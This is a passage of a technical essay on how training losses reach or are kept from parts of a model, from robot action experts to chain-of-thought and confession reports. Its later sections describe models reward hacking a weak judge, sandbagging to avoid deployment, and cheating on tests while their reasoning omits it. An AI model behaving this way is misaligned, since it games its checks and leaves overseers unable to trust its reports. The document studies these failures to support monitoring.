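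Neither of the tests in the previous section would reveal this. The gradient test examines only the current loss, and the two training runs being compared start from the same saved weights, which the captions have already affected. A builder who claims that language never shaped the core has to check how every pretrained component was made. The agents that Das and colleagues isolated meet this stricter standard, since they learned only from exploring and predicting what they would see.

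Whether earlier training on language does harm is a separate question. Fang compared four frozen encoders by how well a small classifier could tell, from the symbols, which of 25 positions an object occupied. An encoder trained to predict video reached 28.1%, a small network trained in the test environment 26.1%, CLIP 23.1% and an untrained network 12.5%. Fang concludes that learning from physical interaction produces better symbols than learning from language. But the encoders also differed in size, design and training images, and each was run only three times. Captions also seldom describe position precisely, so a test on colours or kinds of object might have favoured CLIP.

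### Protecting the language model from the robot

In robotics, designers often want a network to keep the language it learned in pretraining. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, which can describe images and answer questions about them, and then learns from recorded movements to control a robot. Ideally, it would still understand instructions about objects that never appeared in the robot data.

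*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with the usual way of doing this. Their team at the robotics company Physical Intelligence had built an earlier model, π0, by attaching a smaller network, called an action expert, to a vision-language model, called the backbone. The expert starts with random weights, and its early gradients flow back into a backbone that already works. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

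The expert learns by flow matching. During training, it receives a recorded movement mixed with random noise and learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. In use, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in a few steps, which produces smooth movements quickly. Knowledge insulation stops the gradient of the training loss for this process, the flow loss, from reaching the backbone.

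The cut goes inside the attention layers, where the expert takes information from the backbone. Each item produces a key and a value, and the item receiving information produces a query. The better the query matches an item's key, the more of that item's value goes into the result. Suppose the expert's query is 1, and two backbone items have keys of 0 and values of 1 and 3. Both keys match the query equally well, so the expert takes half of each value and gets 2.

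Both the keys and the values need to be detached. In the example, the derivative of the result is 0.5 for each value. It is −0.5 for the first key and 0.5 for the second, because raising the second key would shift weight towards the 3. If only the keys or only the values were detached, gradients would still reach the backbone through the other.

The expert takes keys and values from the backbone at all 18 layers, so failing to detach even one layer would let gradient from the flow loss into the backbone. *FineART* (2026), which uses the same method for a two-armed robot, explains why detaching all of them makes that gradient exactly zero. Information passes only from the backbone to the expert, so these keys and values are the only path the gradient could take back.

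### The action loss that remains

An insulated backbone that has learned only from web images and text may not represent what a robot needs. Driess and colleagues therefore also train the backbone to predict the robot's movements as discrete tokens, as it does words. They consider detaching sensible only if the backbone has this second source of training. They prevent the expert from attending to the discrete tokens, because it could otherwise copy the answer from them.

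Action data therefore still changes the weights that produce the model's words. The cut guarantees only that one task loss, the flow loss, doesn't train those weights. The loss on discrete movements is also a task loss and can reach all of them, so the cut doesn't give text protection in the strict sense. Someone who read only that "gradients do not flow from the action expert to the backbone" could easily assume a stronger guarantee.

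The backbone also still affects the action part in the forward pass. In the two robot models studied in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the action part receives the scene and the instruction only through the backbone's output. If that output represents the instruction incorrectly, insulation can't prevent the error from affecting the robot's movements.

### How much the cut contributes

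Driess and colleagues tested what happens without each part of their method, running ten trials per task for each version. When they froze the backbone completely, the most obvious way to protect it, the reported performance was 0%. Freezing preserved the model's language abilities, but its internal states weren't good enough for controlling a robot.

Removing only the stop-gradient had mixed effects. Without it, the model had trouble following instructions on a task that involved opening a drawer and putting objects into it, in a room the robot had never seen. The model performed well at clearing a table when it was trained on a single type of robot, but its completion of that task dropped when training covered many types.

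The full method also continues to train the backbone on ordinary image and text data. With this data, the version without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well in several tests, so the data and the stop-gradient can partly substitute for each other. The data was particularly important for handling unfamiliar objects. The stop-gradient prevents one loss from overwriting the backbone's knowledge, but it doesn't refresh knowledge that the discrete action loss may be eroding.

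The earlier π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance on clearing the table. But π0 lacked the detach, the discrete action loss, and the image and text data, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the detach alone. Driess and colleagues mostly credit the discrete tokens for the faster learning, since a model trained on those alone learned just as fast. Training with both kinds of action adds about 20% to the computation per step, but the faster learning more than offsets this.

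The advantage was smaller on other benchmarks. In DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 against 0.49 ± 0.09 for π0. In the LIBERO simulator, it scored a record 96.0% on a suite of 90 tasks but only 85.8% on the suite of long tasks, where a competing model scored 94.5%. Driess and colleagues say its language following is still far from perfect, probably because patterns in the training data let the model ignore the instruction.

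Later projects have adopted the method, sometimes for only part of the training. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, blocks the flow loss from reaching the backbone while the losses on action tokens and annotations train it. The parts that predict those tokens are removed before the robot goes into use. Inspecting the finished network wouldn't reveal that those losses had trained it, so anyone judging a claim of insulation also needs the training recipe.

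The model in *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) shows why the recipe has to cover every stage. Its backbone first learned from action tokens, then stayed frozen while the action expert trained. In the last stage, the designers removed the insulation and trained the whole model on robot data alone. The study finds that action training made depth information harder to decode from the backbone's later layers. It compares the original and fully trained models, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the stage without insulation.

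### Letting some of the gradient through

A detach blocks useful gradients along with harmful ones. In *AEGIS*, Singh (2026) tries to remove only the harmful part. The flow loss still trains the language model, even though the name stands for Anchor-Enforced Gradient Isolation System.

Before robot training, the method records the mean and variance of each layer's activations (the numbers inside the network) while the model processes 3,000 questions about images. During robot training, a penalty measures how far the activations are from these recorded values. The program computes two gradients for each layer, one for the flow loss and one for the penalty. If following the flow-loss gradient would increase the penalty, the program subtracts the part of that gradient responsible for the increase.

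For example, suppose a layer has two weights, and the gradient is (3, −1) for the flow loss and (0, 2) for the penalty. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the flow loss would raise the second weight, which would increase the penalty. The method changes the flow gradient to (3, 0), so the flow loss no longer changes the second weight but still changes the first as before. In Singh's experiment, this kind of conflict occurred in about half the layers at any given step, but removing it reduced the squared length of the gradient by only 0.62% on average.

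Singh trained a 3-billion-weight model for 1,500 steps on robot data and then tested it on 5,000 questions about images from the OK-VQA benchmark.

| Training method | Does the flow loss train the language model? | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No robot training | – | 60.15 |
| Unrestricted | Yes | 57.36 |
| Stop-gradient with action tokens | No | 59.61 |
| LoRA (training small added matrices only) | Yes, through the added matrices | 59.32 |
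| AEGIS | Yes, after removing conflicts | 60.23 |

The half-point drop with the stop-gradient could have come from the action-token loss, which the design still allows to train the language model, so the drop doesn't show that gradients got past the stop-gradient. Singh at one point attributes this version's weaker action learning to its "frozen" language model, but the listed settings include a learning rate for that model. That rate was a quarter of the one AEGIS used, which could also explain some of the difference in how well the actions trained.

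Driess and colleagues recommend continuing to train on ordinary images and text as part of their method, but none of the versions in this comparison did. Singh left this out deliberately because AEGIS aims to make such data unnecessary. The reported margins of error come from resampling the test questions, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The scores for the stop-gradient, LoRA and AEGIS all differ by less than one percentage point, and a second training run might reorder them.

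AEGIS also gives up the exact guarantee. Its penalty tracks only the mean and variance of the activations, and a layer can change what it computes while both stay the same. The penalty also compares activations on robot images with those recorded on ordinary images, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model would still answer the original questions in the same way. AEGIS removes conflicts exactly only from the gradient. The optimiser then rescales each weight's step separately and adds momentum, which can bring back some movement in the removed direction.

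The method adds about 40% to training time. Singh measured how well the model predicted recorded movements but did not test AEGIS on how often a robot completed its tasks, the measure on which knowledge insulation showed its clearest benefit.

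## Text that is sampled and then rewarded

Detaching works when a loss reaches the weights through a chain of derivatives. Language models that reason or act in words usually also go through another kind of training, in which the model samples each word at random according to its own probabilities. A grader (a program or another model) then scores the episode, and the score becomes the reward. This reward still trains the model, even though the sampled words are integers and carry no gradient.

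### One rewarded word

In a simple example, a model outputs one word, "yes" or "no". Its one adjustable number, the logit *z*, sets the probability of "yes" to *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so *p* = 0.5 when *z* = 0. A grader gives a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The expected reward is therefore *p*, and its derivative with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *z* = 0.

The training program can't differentiate the grader, but it can estimate this slope from samples. For each sampled word, it computes the derivative of the word's log probability with respect to *z* and multiplies it by the reward. The derivative is 1 − *p* = 0.5 for "yes" and −*p* = −0.5 for "no". Half the episodes therefore contribute 1 × 0.5 and the other half 0 × (−0.5), for an average of 0.25. This estimate is called a policy gradient. A step of size 1 moves *z* to 0.25 and raises the probability of "yes"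 to 0.56.

Detaching the sampled word or the reward leaves the 0.25 unchanged, because neither carries a gradient. The gradient enters through the log-probability. Detaching the log-probability would stop it, but that amounts to deleting the word from the loss. A gradient test therefore has to start from the loss the optimiser minimises, which is minus the reward times the log-probability, and not from the reward.

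### A text followed by an answer

Suppose the model reads a prompt *x*, writes a text *t*, and then gives an answer *y*. Given the prompt, the probability of this text and answer is *p*(*t* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*). The expected reward *J* is the sum of this probability times the reward *R*(*t*, *y*) over all possible texts and answers.

Once a text and an answer are fixed, their reward doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities have a gradient. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the sum into an average over sampled episodes, which a program can estimate. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the average splits in two:

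∇*J* = E[*R*(*t*, *y*) ∇log *p*(*t* | *x*)] + E[*R*(*t*, *y*) ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*)]

E is the average over episodes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The *text term*, on the left, changes which texts the model writes, and the *answer term*, on the right, changes how it answers after a given text. Both terms contain the full reward, even if the grader reads only the answer.

For example, suppose a model given a sum first writes either "work it out" or "guess", each half the time. It answers correctly 90% of the time after "work it out" and 50% of the time after "guess", and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the logit for "work it out" is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1, so training makes that text more common. This is desirable here, but the same formula would also make plans to tamper with the test more common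 if they led to more reward.

Most of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each prompt. It subtracts the attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The result, called the advantage, replaces *R* in the formula. Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy, but the objective still trains the text. In the yes/no example, subtracting 0.5 makes each word contribute 0.25, so the average contribution is unchanged.

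### When the text term vanishes

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) work out in *BOW* when a reward on the answer stops shaping the text before it. Their model reasons about the next word of a passage and then predicts that word. If the predictions don't depend on the reasoning, every reasoning text gets the same average reward. The text term is then that constant times the average of ∇log *p*(*t* | *x*), which is zero because the probabilities of all possible texts always sum to 1, so their changes must cancel.

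In the arithmetic example, if both texts led to a correct answer 70% of the time, the gradient on the text's logit would be 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.7) = 0. The answer term would still be nonzero, so the model could keep learning to answer correctly.

When the text makes no difference to the reward, the reward's updates to the text cancel out on average, though individual batches still push it in random directions. Shen, Xu and colleagues call such text a "decorative byproduct". An answer reward does train reasoning that helps to produce the answer, so it is hard to have reasoning that is both useful and protected from the reward.

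The human evaluation fits this account. For 150 passages, annotators chose the reasoning that best covered the plausible next words, with ties allowed. They chose the original model's reasoning for 48% of passages, and the reasoning of a model rewarded only for its predicted word for 25%. The grader had never scored the rewarded model's reasoning. Some of the drop may come from the prompt, which asked for the single most likely word.

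BOW makes the text indispensable by having a frozen language model predict the next word from the reasoning, without the passage. The main reward is the probability this model gives to the true next word. When BOW also penalized narrowing the options too soon, annotators chose the resulting reasoning for 83% of passages. BOW gets informative text by training it directly, so it doesn't protect the text from the training objective.

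### Masking the text

A loss mask multiplies the log-probability of chosen tokens by 0 in the training loss. Masking the text removes the text term and keeps the answer term. In the arithmetic example, the gradient on the text's logit falls from 0.1 to 0, while the model still learns to answer better after either text. The mask protects the text only from the direct effect of the text term, because the answer term can still change the text through shared weights.

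The mask removes the text's own gradient, but it doesn't give objective independence, because the grader may still read the text, which can then affect how the answer is trained. Suppose the model writes "checked" or "unsure" and then answers correctly half the time in either case. The grader gives a reward of 1 for any answer after "checked", but only for a correct answer after "unsure". The gradient towards correct answers is then 0.25 after "unsure" and zero after "checked", where correct and incorrect answers earn the same reward and their contributions cancel.

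Some effects of the text on the reward don't have this result. If the text comes first and the grader adds a bonus of 0.2 for politeness, whatever the answer, the bonus cancels out of the answer term on average, because it multiplies the average of ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*), which is zero for each text. But GRPO's division by the spread can bring the influence back, because a bonus that only some attempts receive usually increases the spread and shrinks the advantages.

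Masked text can also affect training through its length. Some programs divide each episode's loss by its number of tokens. If that number includes masked tokens, a 10-token answer after 90 masked tokens gets a tenth of the weight it would have alone, so the model learns less from answers that follow long texts. Counting only unmasked tokens fixes this.

### Text before the answer and text after it

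Another measure is to show the grader only the answer. This prevents the rest of the text from persuading the grader, but any other effect depends on whether the model writes that text before or after the answer.

Text written before the answer, like any chain of thought, lacks objective independence because it can change the answer. It also lacks text protection unless a mask removes the text term. If the text comes after the answer, the answer is already fixed and the text can't change the reward, so it has objective independence.

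Such a reward also gives no push, on average, to text written after the answer. Suppose a correct answer has earned 1, and the model then writes "sure" or "unsure" with equal probability. The two words contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to the gradient, which cancel on average. A mask still helps because it removes the random pushes from individual samples. If the program divides by the full length of the episode, short texts after a well-rewarded answer get more weight than long ones, and a mask removes this bias too.

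| Measure | Text before the answer | Text after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detach the sampled words | No effect on either promise | No effect on either promise |
| Mask the text | Stops the reward from training the text directly, but the text still affects the reward | Stops the reward from training the text directly, but a grader may still read it |
| Hide the text from the grader | The reward still trains the text through its effect on the answer | Objective independence, and no average push on the text |
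| Mask and hide | No direct training of the text, but the answer still depends on it | Objective independence, and no direct training of the text |

None of these measures gives core protection, since one set of weights produces both the text and the answer.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader needn't make training worse. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a grader that checked every claim in the reasoning with one that read only the final answer. Checking every claim took a lot of compute and gave inconsistent results, possibly because the grader treated tentative or later corrected steps as final claims. Grading the final answer alone worked well on one test of long factual answers but gave only marginal gains on two others. The study settled on grading summarised reasoning, a compromise that puts the reasoning back under direct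 pressure.

### A separate reward for each part

A designer can also choose a separate reward to train the text. The program computes separate advantages for the text and the answer, then uses two masks to apply each advantage only to the corresponding tokens. Neither reward therefore directly trains the other part of the output.

The separation matters when the text is a report about the answer, such as the model's stated probability of being right. Suppose the program penalises the squared gap between this number and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that honestly attempts a hard problem, is right half the time and reports 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.25, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0 gets no penalty. If this were the only reward and it applied to every token, it would train the model to give wrong answers.

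*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids that outcome without separating the parts, by adding 1 to the same reward when the answer is right. A model that is right with probability *p* and reports *p* then receives an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases as the model is right more often. The paper proves that this reward favours predictions that are both accurate and well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. However, the proof is about the best possible model, which training may not find.

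The combined reward can reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a model with 8 billion weights. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, training for correctness alone gave 40.0% correct answers, the combined reward gave 32.8%, and the paper's own method gave 41.6%. On one set of programming problems, the figures were 32.0%, 26.7% and 31.4%, respectively.

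In this method, the model reasons, answers and then writes a confidence number after a special marker. The number's reward depends on its distance from a target that combines the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were right with whether this attempt was right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 60.8% accuracy, with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error rose to 0.258.

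Ma and colleagues write that the masks keep correctness gradients from affecting confidence, and confidence gradients from affecting correctness. The masks do separate the rewards on individual tokens, but the same weights produce both parts, so an update from either reward can change both. Correctness also sets the target for the confidence number, so a model that gets better at mathematics will learn to report higher numbers. As with a probe, full text protection would be the wrong goal for a confidence report.

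*MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim for the same kind of masks. They trained an agent that reasons before each call to an outside tool, with one reward for the reasoning and another for the tool calls and final answer. They say this separation doesn't make the two abilities independent, because the actions depend on the reasoning and both use the same weights. To reduce the remaining conflict, they also remove the conflicting part of both gradients, while AEGIS removes it from one.

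Their experiment gives little evidence of how much the masks contribute. The untrained model completed 15 of 95 test tasks. Training raised this to 21 with masks alone, 23 with gradient subtraction alone and 25 with both, but each result comes from a single training run. A separate reward can also influence the text itself. The reasoning reward counts keywords from the user's request and measures how similar neighbouring sentences are. Du and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure checks the logic, so a model could learn to write reasoning that only looks relevant.

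A model can also state its confidence before it answers. In *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates its chance of success in about ten tokens, so a system can pass a hard question to another model without first generating an answer. The reward is the negative of the squared difference between this estimate and the model's success rate over several attempts. For a 3-billion-weight model, this training lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.54 to 0.09.

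Li and colleagues train accuracy and confidence together, each with its own reward. They warn that if accuracy is trained first and confidence afterwards, the model may change its answers to suit the confidence reward, for instance by refusing or being evasive. Even then, a confidence number written before the answer can be self-fulfilling. A model that writes 0.1 and then makes little effort will have predicted its failure correctly. No mask prevents this, because the answer depends on the number in the forward pass, and only the answer's own reward works against it. The problem doesn't arise if the model writes the number after the answer.

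### Confessions

In a December 2025 paper, OpenAI introduced *confessions*, a method that rewards a model's account of its own conduct separately from its answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning and give further results in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. After answering, the model writes a report in response to a system message. The report lists the requirements that a good answer should meet, states whether the answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in the report changes the answer's reward.

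This last rule is a form of objective independence, and the method relies on it. If a model lost its task reward by admitting that it had cheated, it would get more reward by hiding the cheating.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the reward, even though the judge can still be fooled. In their illustration, a real attempt at a programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more task reward on average. A false denial in the report might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that admits cheating can point to the evidence, and honesty earns more if the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time. This is a hypothesis, and it could fail for misconduct that is hard to demonstrate.

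OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting violations in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. This supports the argument in cases where the violation is easy to state and check.

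A later run compared confessions before and after training, on kinds of misbehaviour outside the training tasks. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed a specific requirement, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The results were worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where the model reads that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold, and that motive is what matters most to someone using the confession to learn about the model's aims.

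Barak and colleagues name other limits. Models confess less reliably when they misbehaved through confusion than when they did so on purpose. A confession covers the questions in its form, so it may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. It also doesn't prevent the misconduct it reports. In OpenAI's monitoring tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although many of those tests measured the influence of hints and biases, not wrongdoing. The results come from OpenAI staff testing the company's own models, and the staff describe their post as informal and speculative.

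The honesty reward must also not train the answer's tokens. Barak and colleagues expect blatant misconduct to be the easiest to confess convincingly, so the reward could otherwise favour answers with blatant faults over answers with subtle ones. Masking the answer's tokens from the reward prevents this direct effect, but the answer and the confession still share weights. The designers want this sharing because it lets the confession draw on internal activity that the model never put into words.

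### Self-Guide

Self-Guide, the method in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), makes an agent's words about its own progress part of its reward instead of isolating them from training. Before each action, the agent writes a short reason and labels its progress positive, neutral or negative, then chooses the action with this assessment in its context. The program converts the labels to +0.1, 0 and −0.1 and multiplies their sum by a trust factor between 0 and 1. It adds the result to the environment's reward, which is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

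The same advantage, computed from this combined reward, trains both the assessments and the actions. Detaching the converted labels would change nothing, because the policy gradient makes "positive" more likely whenever it comes with a higher reward. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an episode can last 50 steps, a failed episode with 50 positive labels would earn 5 at full trust, while a successful 10-step episode with all positive labels would earn 2.

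Wang and colleagues limit this incentive with a schedule. The trust factor is 0 for the first 40 of 100 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to 0 by step 80. They remove the extra reward at the end because keeping it would pull the agent away from the real task. The table gives success rates for a 1.7-billion-weight model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

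| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Environment reward only, no assessments | 32.0 |
| Assessments written but not used as reward | 49.2 |
| Assessments used as reward from the start | 39.7 |
| Full schedule | 56.3 |
| Schedule without the final reduction | 53.2 |

About 17 of the 24 points gained came from letting the agent write and read assessments, before any label counted as reward. Even in that version, the environment's reward trained the assessments, because the actions depended on them and the text term was therefore active. Wang and colleagues intend this, so that the assessments can improve before the program relies on them.

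The success rates can't show whether the agent's labels became more accurate or just more favorable. But when Wang and colleagues kept the acting model fixed and gave it assessments from progressively later stages of training, its performance improved. The assessments had therefore become more useful for choosing actions, which more favorable labels alone would not explain. Useful assessments can still come with labels that are too favorable, however.

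## Text produced by weights that other losses train

A loss mask stops a reward from training a text directly, but the text can still change if the same weights also produce the answer. Rewarding the answer changes those weights, and so changes the text the model writes on its next attempt, even if no grader has read the text. This is the main way text protection fails in language models, because most of them use one set of weights for everything they write.

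### How training the answer changes the text

A training step of size η on the task loss *L* changes each weight by −η times its entry in the gradient ∇*L*. To estimate the effect on a text *t* written after a prompt *x*, multiply each weight's change by the rate at which the text's log-probability rises with that weight, then add up the results. The sum is a dot product:

Δ log *p*(*t* | *x*) ≈ −η ∇*L* · ∇log *p*(*t* | *x*)

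Masking the text removes the text's term from *L*, but the answer's term remains, and its gradient covers every weight that helped produce the answer. If some of those weights also help produce the text, the dot product is usually not zero, so training on the answer makes the text more or less likely.

A model with two weights, θ and φ, is enough to show this. The model writes "sure" or "unsure", then answers "yes" or "no". The logit for "sure" is θ and the logit for "yes" is θ + φ. Both weights start at 0, so each word has probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", whatever the model wrote first.

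The expected reward is the probability of "yes", and its derivative with respect to each weight is 0.25. A step of size 1 raises both weights to 0.25, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.500 to 0.622 and the probability of "sure" from 0.500 to 0.562. Masking the text wouldn't prevent this, because the text had no effect on the reward and its own term in the gradient was already zero on average.

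The task loss is minus the expected reward, so its gradient is (−0.25, −0.25), and the gradient of the log-probability of "sure" is (0.5, 0). The formula therefore predicts a change of 0.125, which is close to the actual change of 0.117. The approximation gets better as the step gets smaller, but it assumes plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's step separately, so a step can change the text even when the dot product is zero, unless the text and the answer have no weights in common.

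The drift continues as long as the answer keeps improving. In the example, θ and φ always get the same gradient, so once the model answers "yes" 90% of the time, it writes "sure" 75% of the time. This happens whether or not "sure" is an accurate description. If the logit for "yes" were φ − θ, the same reward would make "sure" rarer, and if it were φ alone, "sure" would stay at 0.5.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland that writes the change in an output's log-probability as −η times three factors. The first describes how the loss pushes the scores on the training example. The second measures how far the training example's output and the output being measured depend on the same weights. The third converts a change in scores into a change in log-probability. In the two-weight model these are −0.25, 1 and 0.5, which again gives 0.125. The formula covers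 one token, so the change for a whole text is the sum over its tokens. It also applies to prompts that never occurred in training, so the task loss can change the text the model produces for those prompts too.

A designer can measure the drift by saving a few hundred texts with their prompts, recording each text's log-probability, training on the masked loss and computing the log-probabilities again. The comparison has to be text by text because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. In the example, the log-probability of "sure" rises by 0.117 and that of "unsure" falls by 0.133, so the average over texts sampled from the original model barely changes. The same happens with small steps in general, because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1.

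### Gradients that return through attention

In a transformer, gradients from the answer's loss can also reach the computation that produced the text. The model computes a hidden state for each token at each layer, and attention passes information from the hidden states of earlier tokens to later ones. The backward pass follows this path in reverse, carrying gradients from the answer's loss to the hidden states at the text's positions, and from there to the weights that computed them. A loss mask doesn't block these gradients, because it only removes the losses on the text's own tokens.

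Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the parts of the gradient by imagining that each position has its own copy of the weights, with all copies equal. If ℓ*ⱼ* is the loss on the token predicted at position *j*, and θ*ᵢ* is the copy of the weights at position *i*, the full gradient is

∇ℓ = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ*₌*ᵢ*,*ᵢ*₊₁,… ∇ℓ*ⱼ* with respect to θ*ᵢ*

Each loss sends gradients to its own position and every earlier one, so two positions that predict text followed by two that predict an answer give ten terms. The table shows how many remain under each measure.

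| Measure | Text losses at text positions | Answer losses at text positions | Answer losses at answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Text masked | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Text masked and its states detached | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Detaching the keys and values stored at the text's positions in every layer removes the four terms in the middle column. The answer can still use the text, since detaching doesn't change the stored numbers. But the three terms in the last column still train the weights that will write the next text, so the dot product is still not zero and the text can still drift.

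The exact position of the detach also affects what gets trained. Wu and colleagues detached the hidden states before multiplying them by the weights that produce keys and values, so later losses still trained those weights. Detaching the keys and values themselves would block that path, but the answer's loss would still train the same weights, because they also produce the keys and values at the answer's positions. A language model predicts the first token of the answer from the last token of the text, so detaching everything at that position would leave part of the answer untrained. A separator token between the text and the answer avoids this problem.

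### What the cut through attention costs

To find out how much models rely on these gradients, Wu and colleagues trained transformers in which no loss could send gradients to an earlier position. In their first task, which was artificial, the correct output was sometimes the current input and sometimes a sum of sines computed from the previous ten inputs. An ordinary model learned to compute the sine of each input as it arrived, although this didn't help it predict the output at that position. The model without these gradients didn't learn to do this. When the sum was the correct output 30% of the time, its normalised loss was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero.

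On ordinary English the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-weight model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 without the backward gradients. A model that couldn't use earlier positions reached 5.33, so removing those gradients lost about 6% of the benefit of context. Most of what earlier positions computed for their own predictions was also useful to later positions.

The gap grew with size in a second set of models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Those models had already finished ordinary training before Wu and colleagues removed the gradients, so some of the gap may be caused by switching methods. Even the largest is small by current standards, and removing the gradients could substantially harm performance in a large reasoning model, whose written reasoning exists to prepare an answer.

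These experiments measure how useful the gradients are, not how much they change the words. The experiments still matter to anyone who treats the words as evidence, because they show that training can lead a model to use a text's positions for computation that serves later tokens and needn't appear in the text. Wu and colleagues suggest that models trained without these gradients may be easier to interpret for this reason, but they didn't test it.

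### Evidence that outputs affect reasoning

Researchers have seen reinforcement learning on a model's outputs also change its chain of thought, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The size of the effect in commercial models is much less certain.

In an appendix to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests why the dot product might be large. He argues that a model may not strongly distinguish between its thinking and output fields, and sometimes thinks in the output. Training that makes the output look good would then make the thinking look good too. In terms of the formula, the dot product would be large because the two kinds of text would depend on the same weights in nearly the same way.

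Greenblatt's current guess is that this helps explain why Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's, but he reports no experiment that isolates the effect. Another possible cause he mentions is that the examples used to start off a model's reasoning may show models reaching conclusions without writing down how. Either way, he expects training to mainly affect how readily a model writes down reasoning it could do silently, not its ability to do hard reasoning without writing.

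The text is also influenced by a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which is common in reinforcement learning. It discourages the model from drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy saved before this stage of training. For each sampled token, the program subtracts β × log(*p*/*p*ᵣ) from the reward, where *p* is the token's probability under the current model, *p*ᵣ is its probability under the reference and β sets the penalty's strength. If β is 0.02, a token that is twice as likely under the current model as under the reference lowers the reward by about 0.014. The penalty normally covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so it directly influences the text even when no grader reads it.

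In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported a preliminary comparison of training runs with and without this penalty. They trained open models on very hard programming problems in an environment where a program could pass the tests by cheating. In the prompt, they described the possible cheats and told the models not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway. The researchers called a model's reasoning unfaithful when it didn't match what the model then did, for example when the model cheated without having mentioned it.

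They repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model with three random seeds, and reasoning was consistently less faithful in the runs with the penalty. With Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size, unfaithful reasoning was already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss. Their explanation is that the models could cheat without first reasoning about it, so the reward for passing the tests did nothing to preserve mentions of cheating in the reasoning, while the penalty pulled the reasoning back towards what the reference model would have written.

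Masking the penalty on the reasoning while keeping it on the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. The remaining half may come from the penalty on the code, which could still affect the reasoning through shared weights, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The study used only three cheats, all simple and described in the prompt, and a language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned them. The researchers also don't know whether the leading companies use such a penalty. Still, a developer who claims not to train a model's reasoning should check every loss term that covers the reasoning tokens, including penalties on length or randomness, and not just what the graders read.

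### Separate models and frozen copies

The simplest complete remedy is to use separate models, with no shared weights, to write the text and produce the answer, and to train only the answering model on the task. If no gradient passes from the answering model into the writing model, the dot product is exactly zero for every text and every step size. In the two-weight example, the logit for "yes" becomes φ. The text's probability stays at 0.5, but the answer's probability reaches only 0.562 after the first step instead of 0.622, because θ no longer contributes to it.

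A separate model has to be stored and run, and each model has to learn separately much of what they could have learned together. Text from a separate model is also poor evidence about the model that acts, because the separate model has no access to what the acting model computed. OpenAI's confessions keep the weights shared for this reason. If the separate model takes in the acting model's internal state, its text will change as that state changes, as in the probes described earlier.

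A designer can freeze one copy of a trained model to write all the text and train a second copy to read it and answer. For a given prompt, the frozen copy writes each text with the same probability throughout training. In a longer conversation, it also reads the second copy's earlier answers, so its later texts can still change. The frozen copy can't learn to write more useful text for the task, and it gradually becomes a worse guide to the model that answers.

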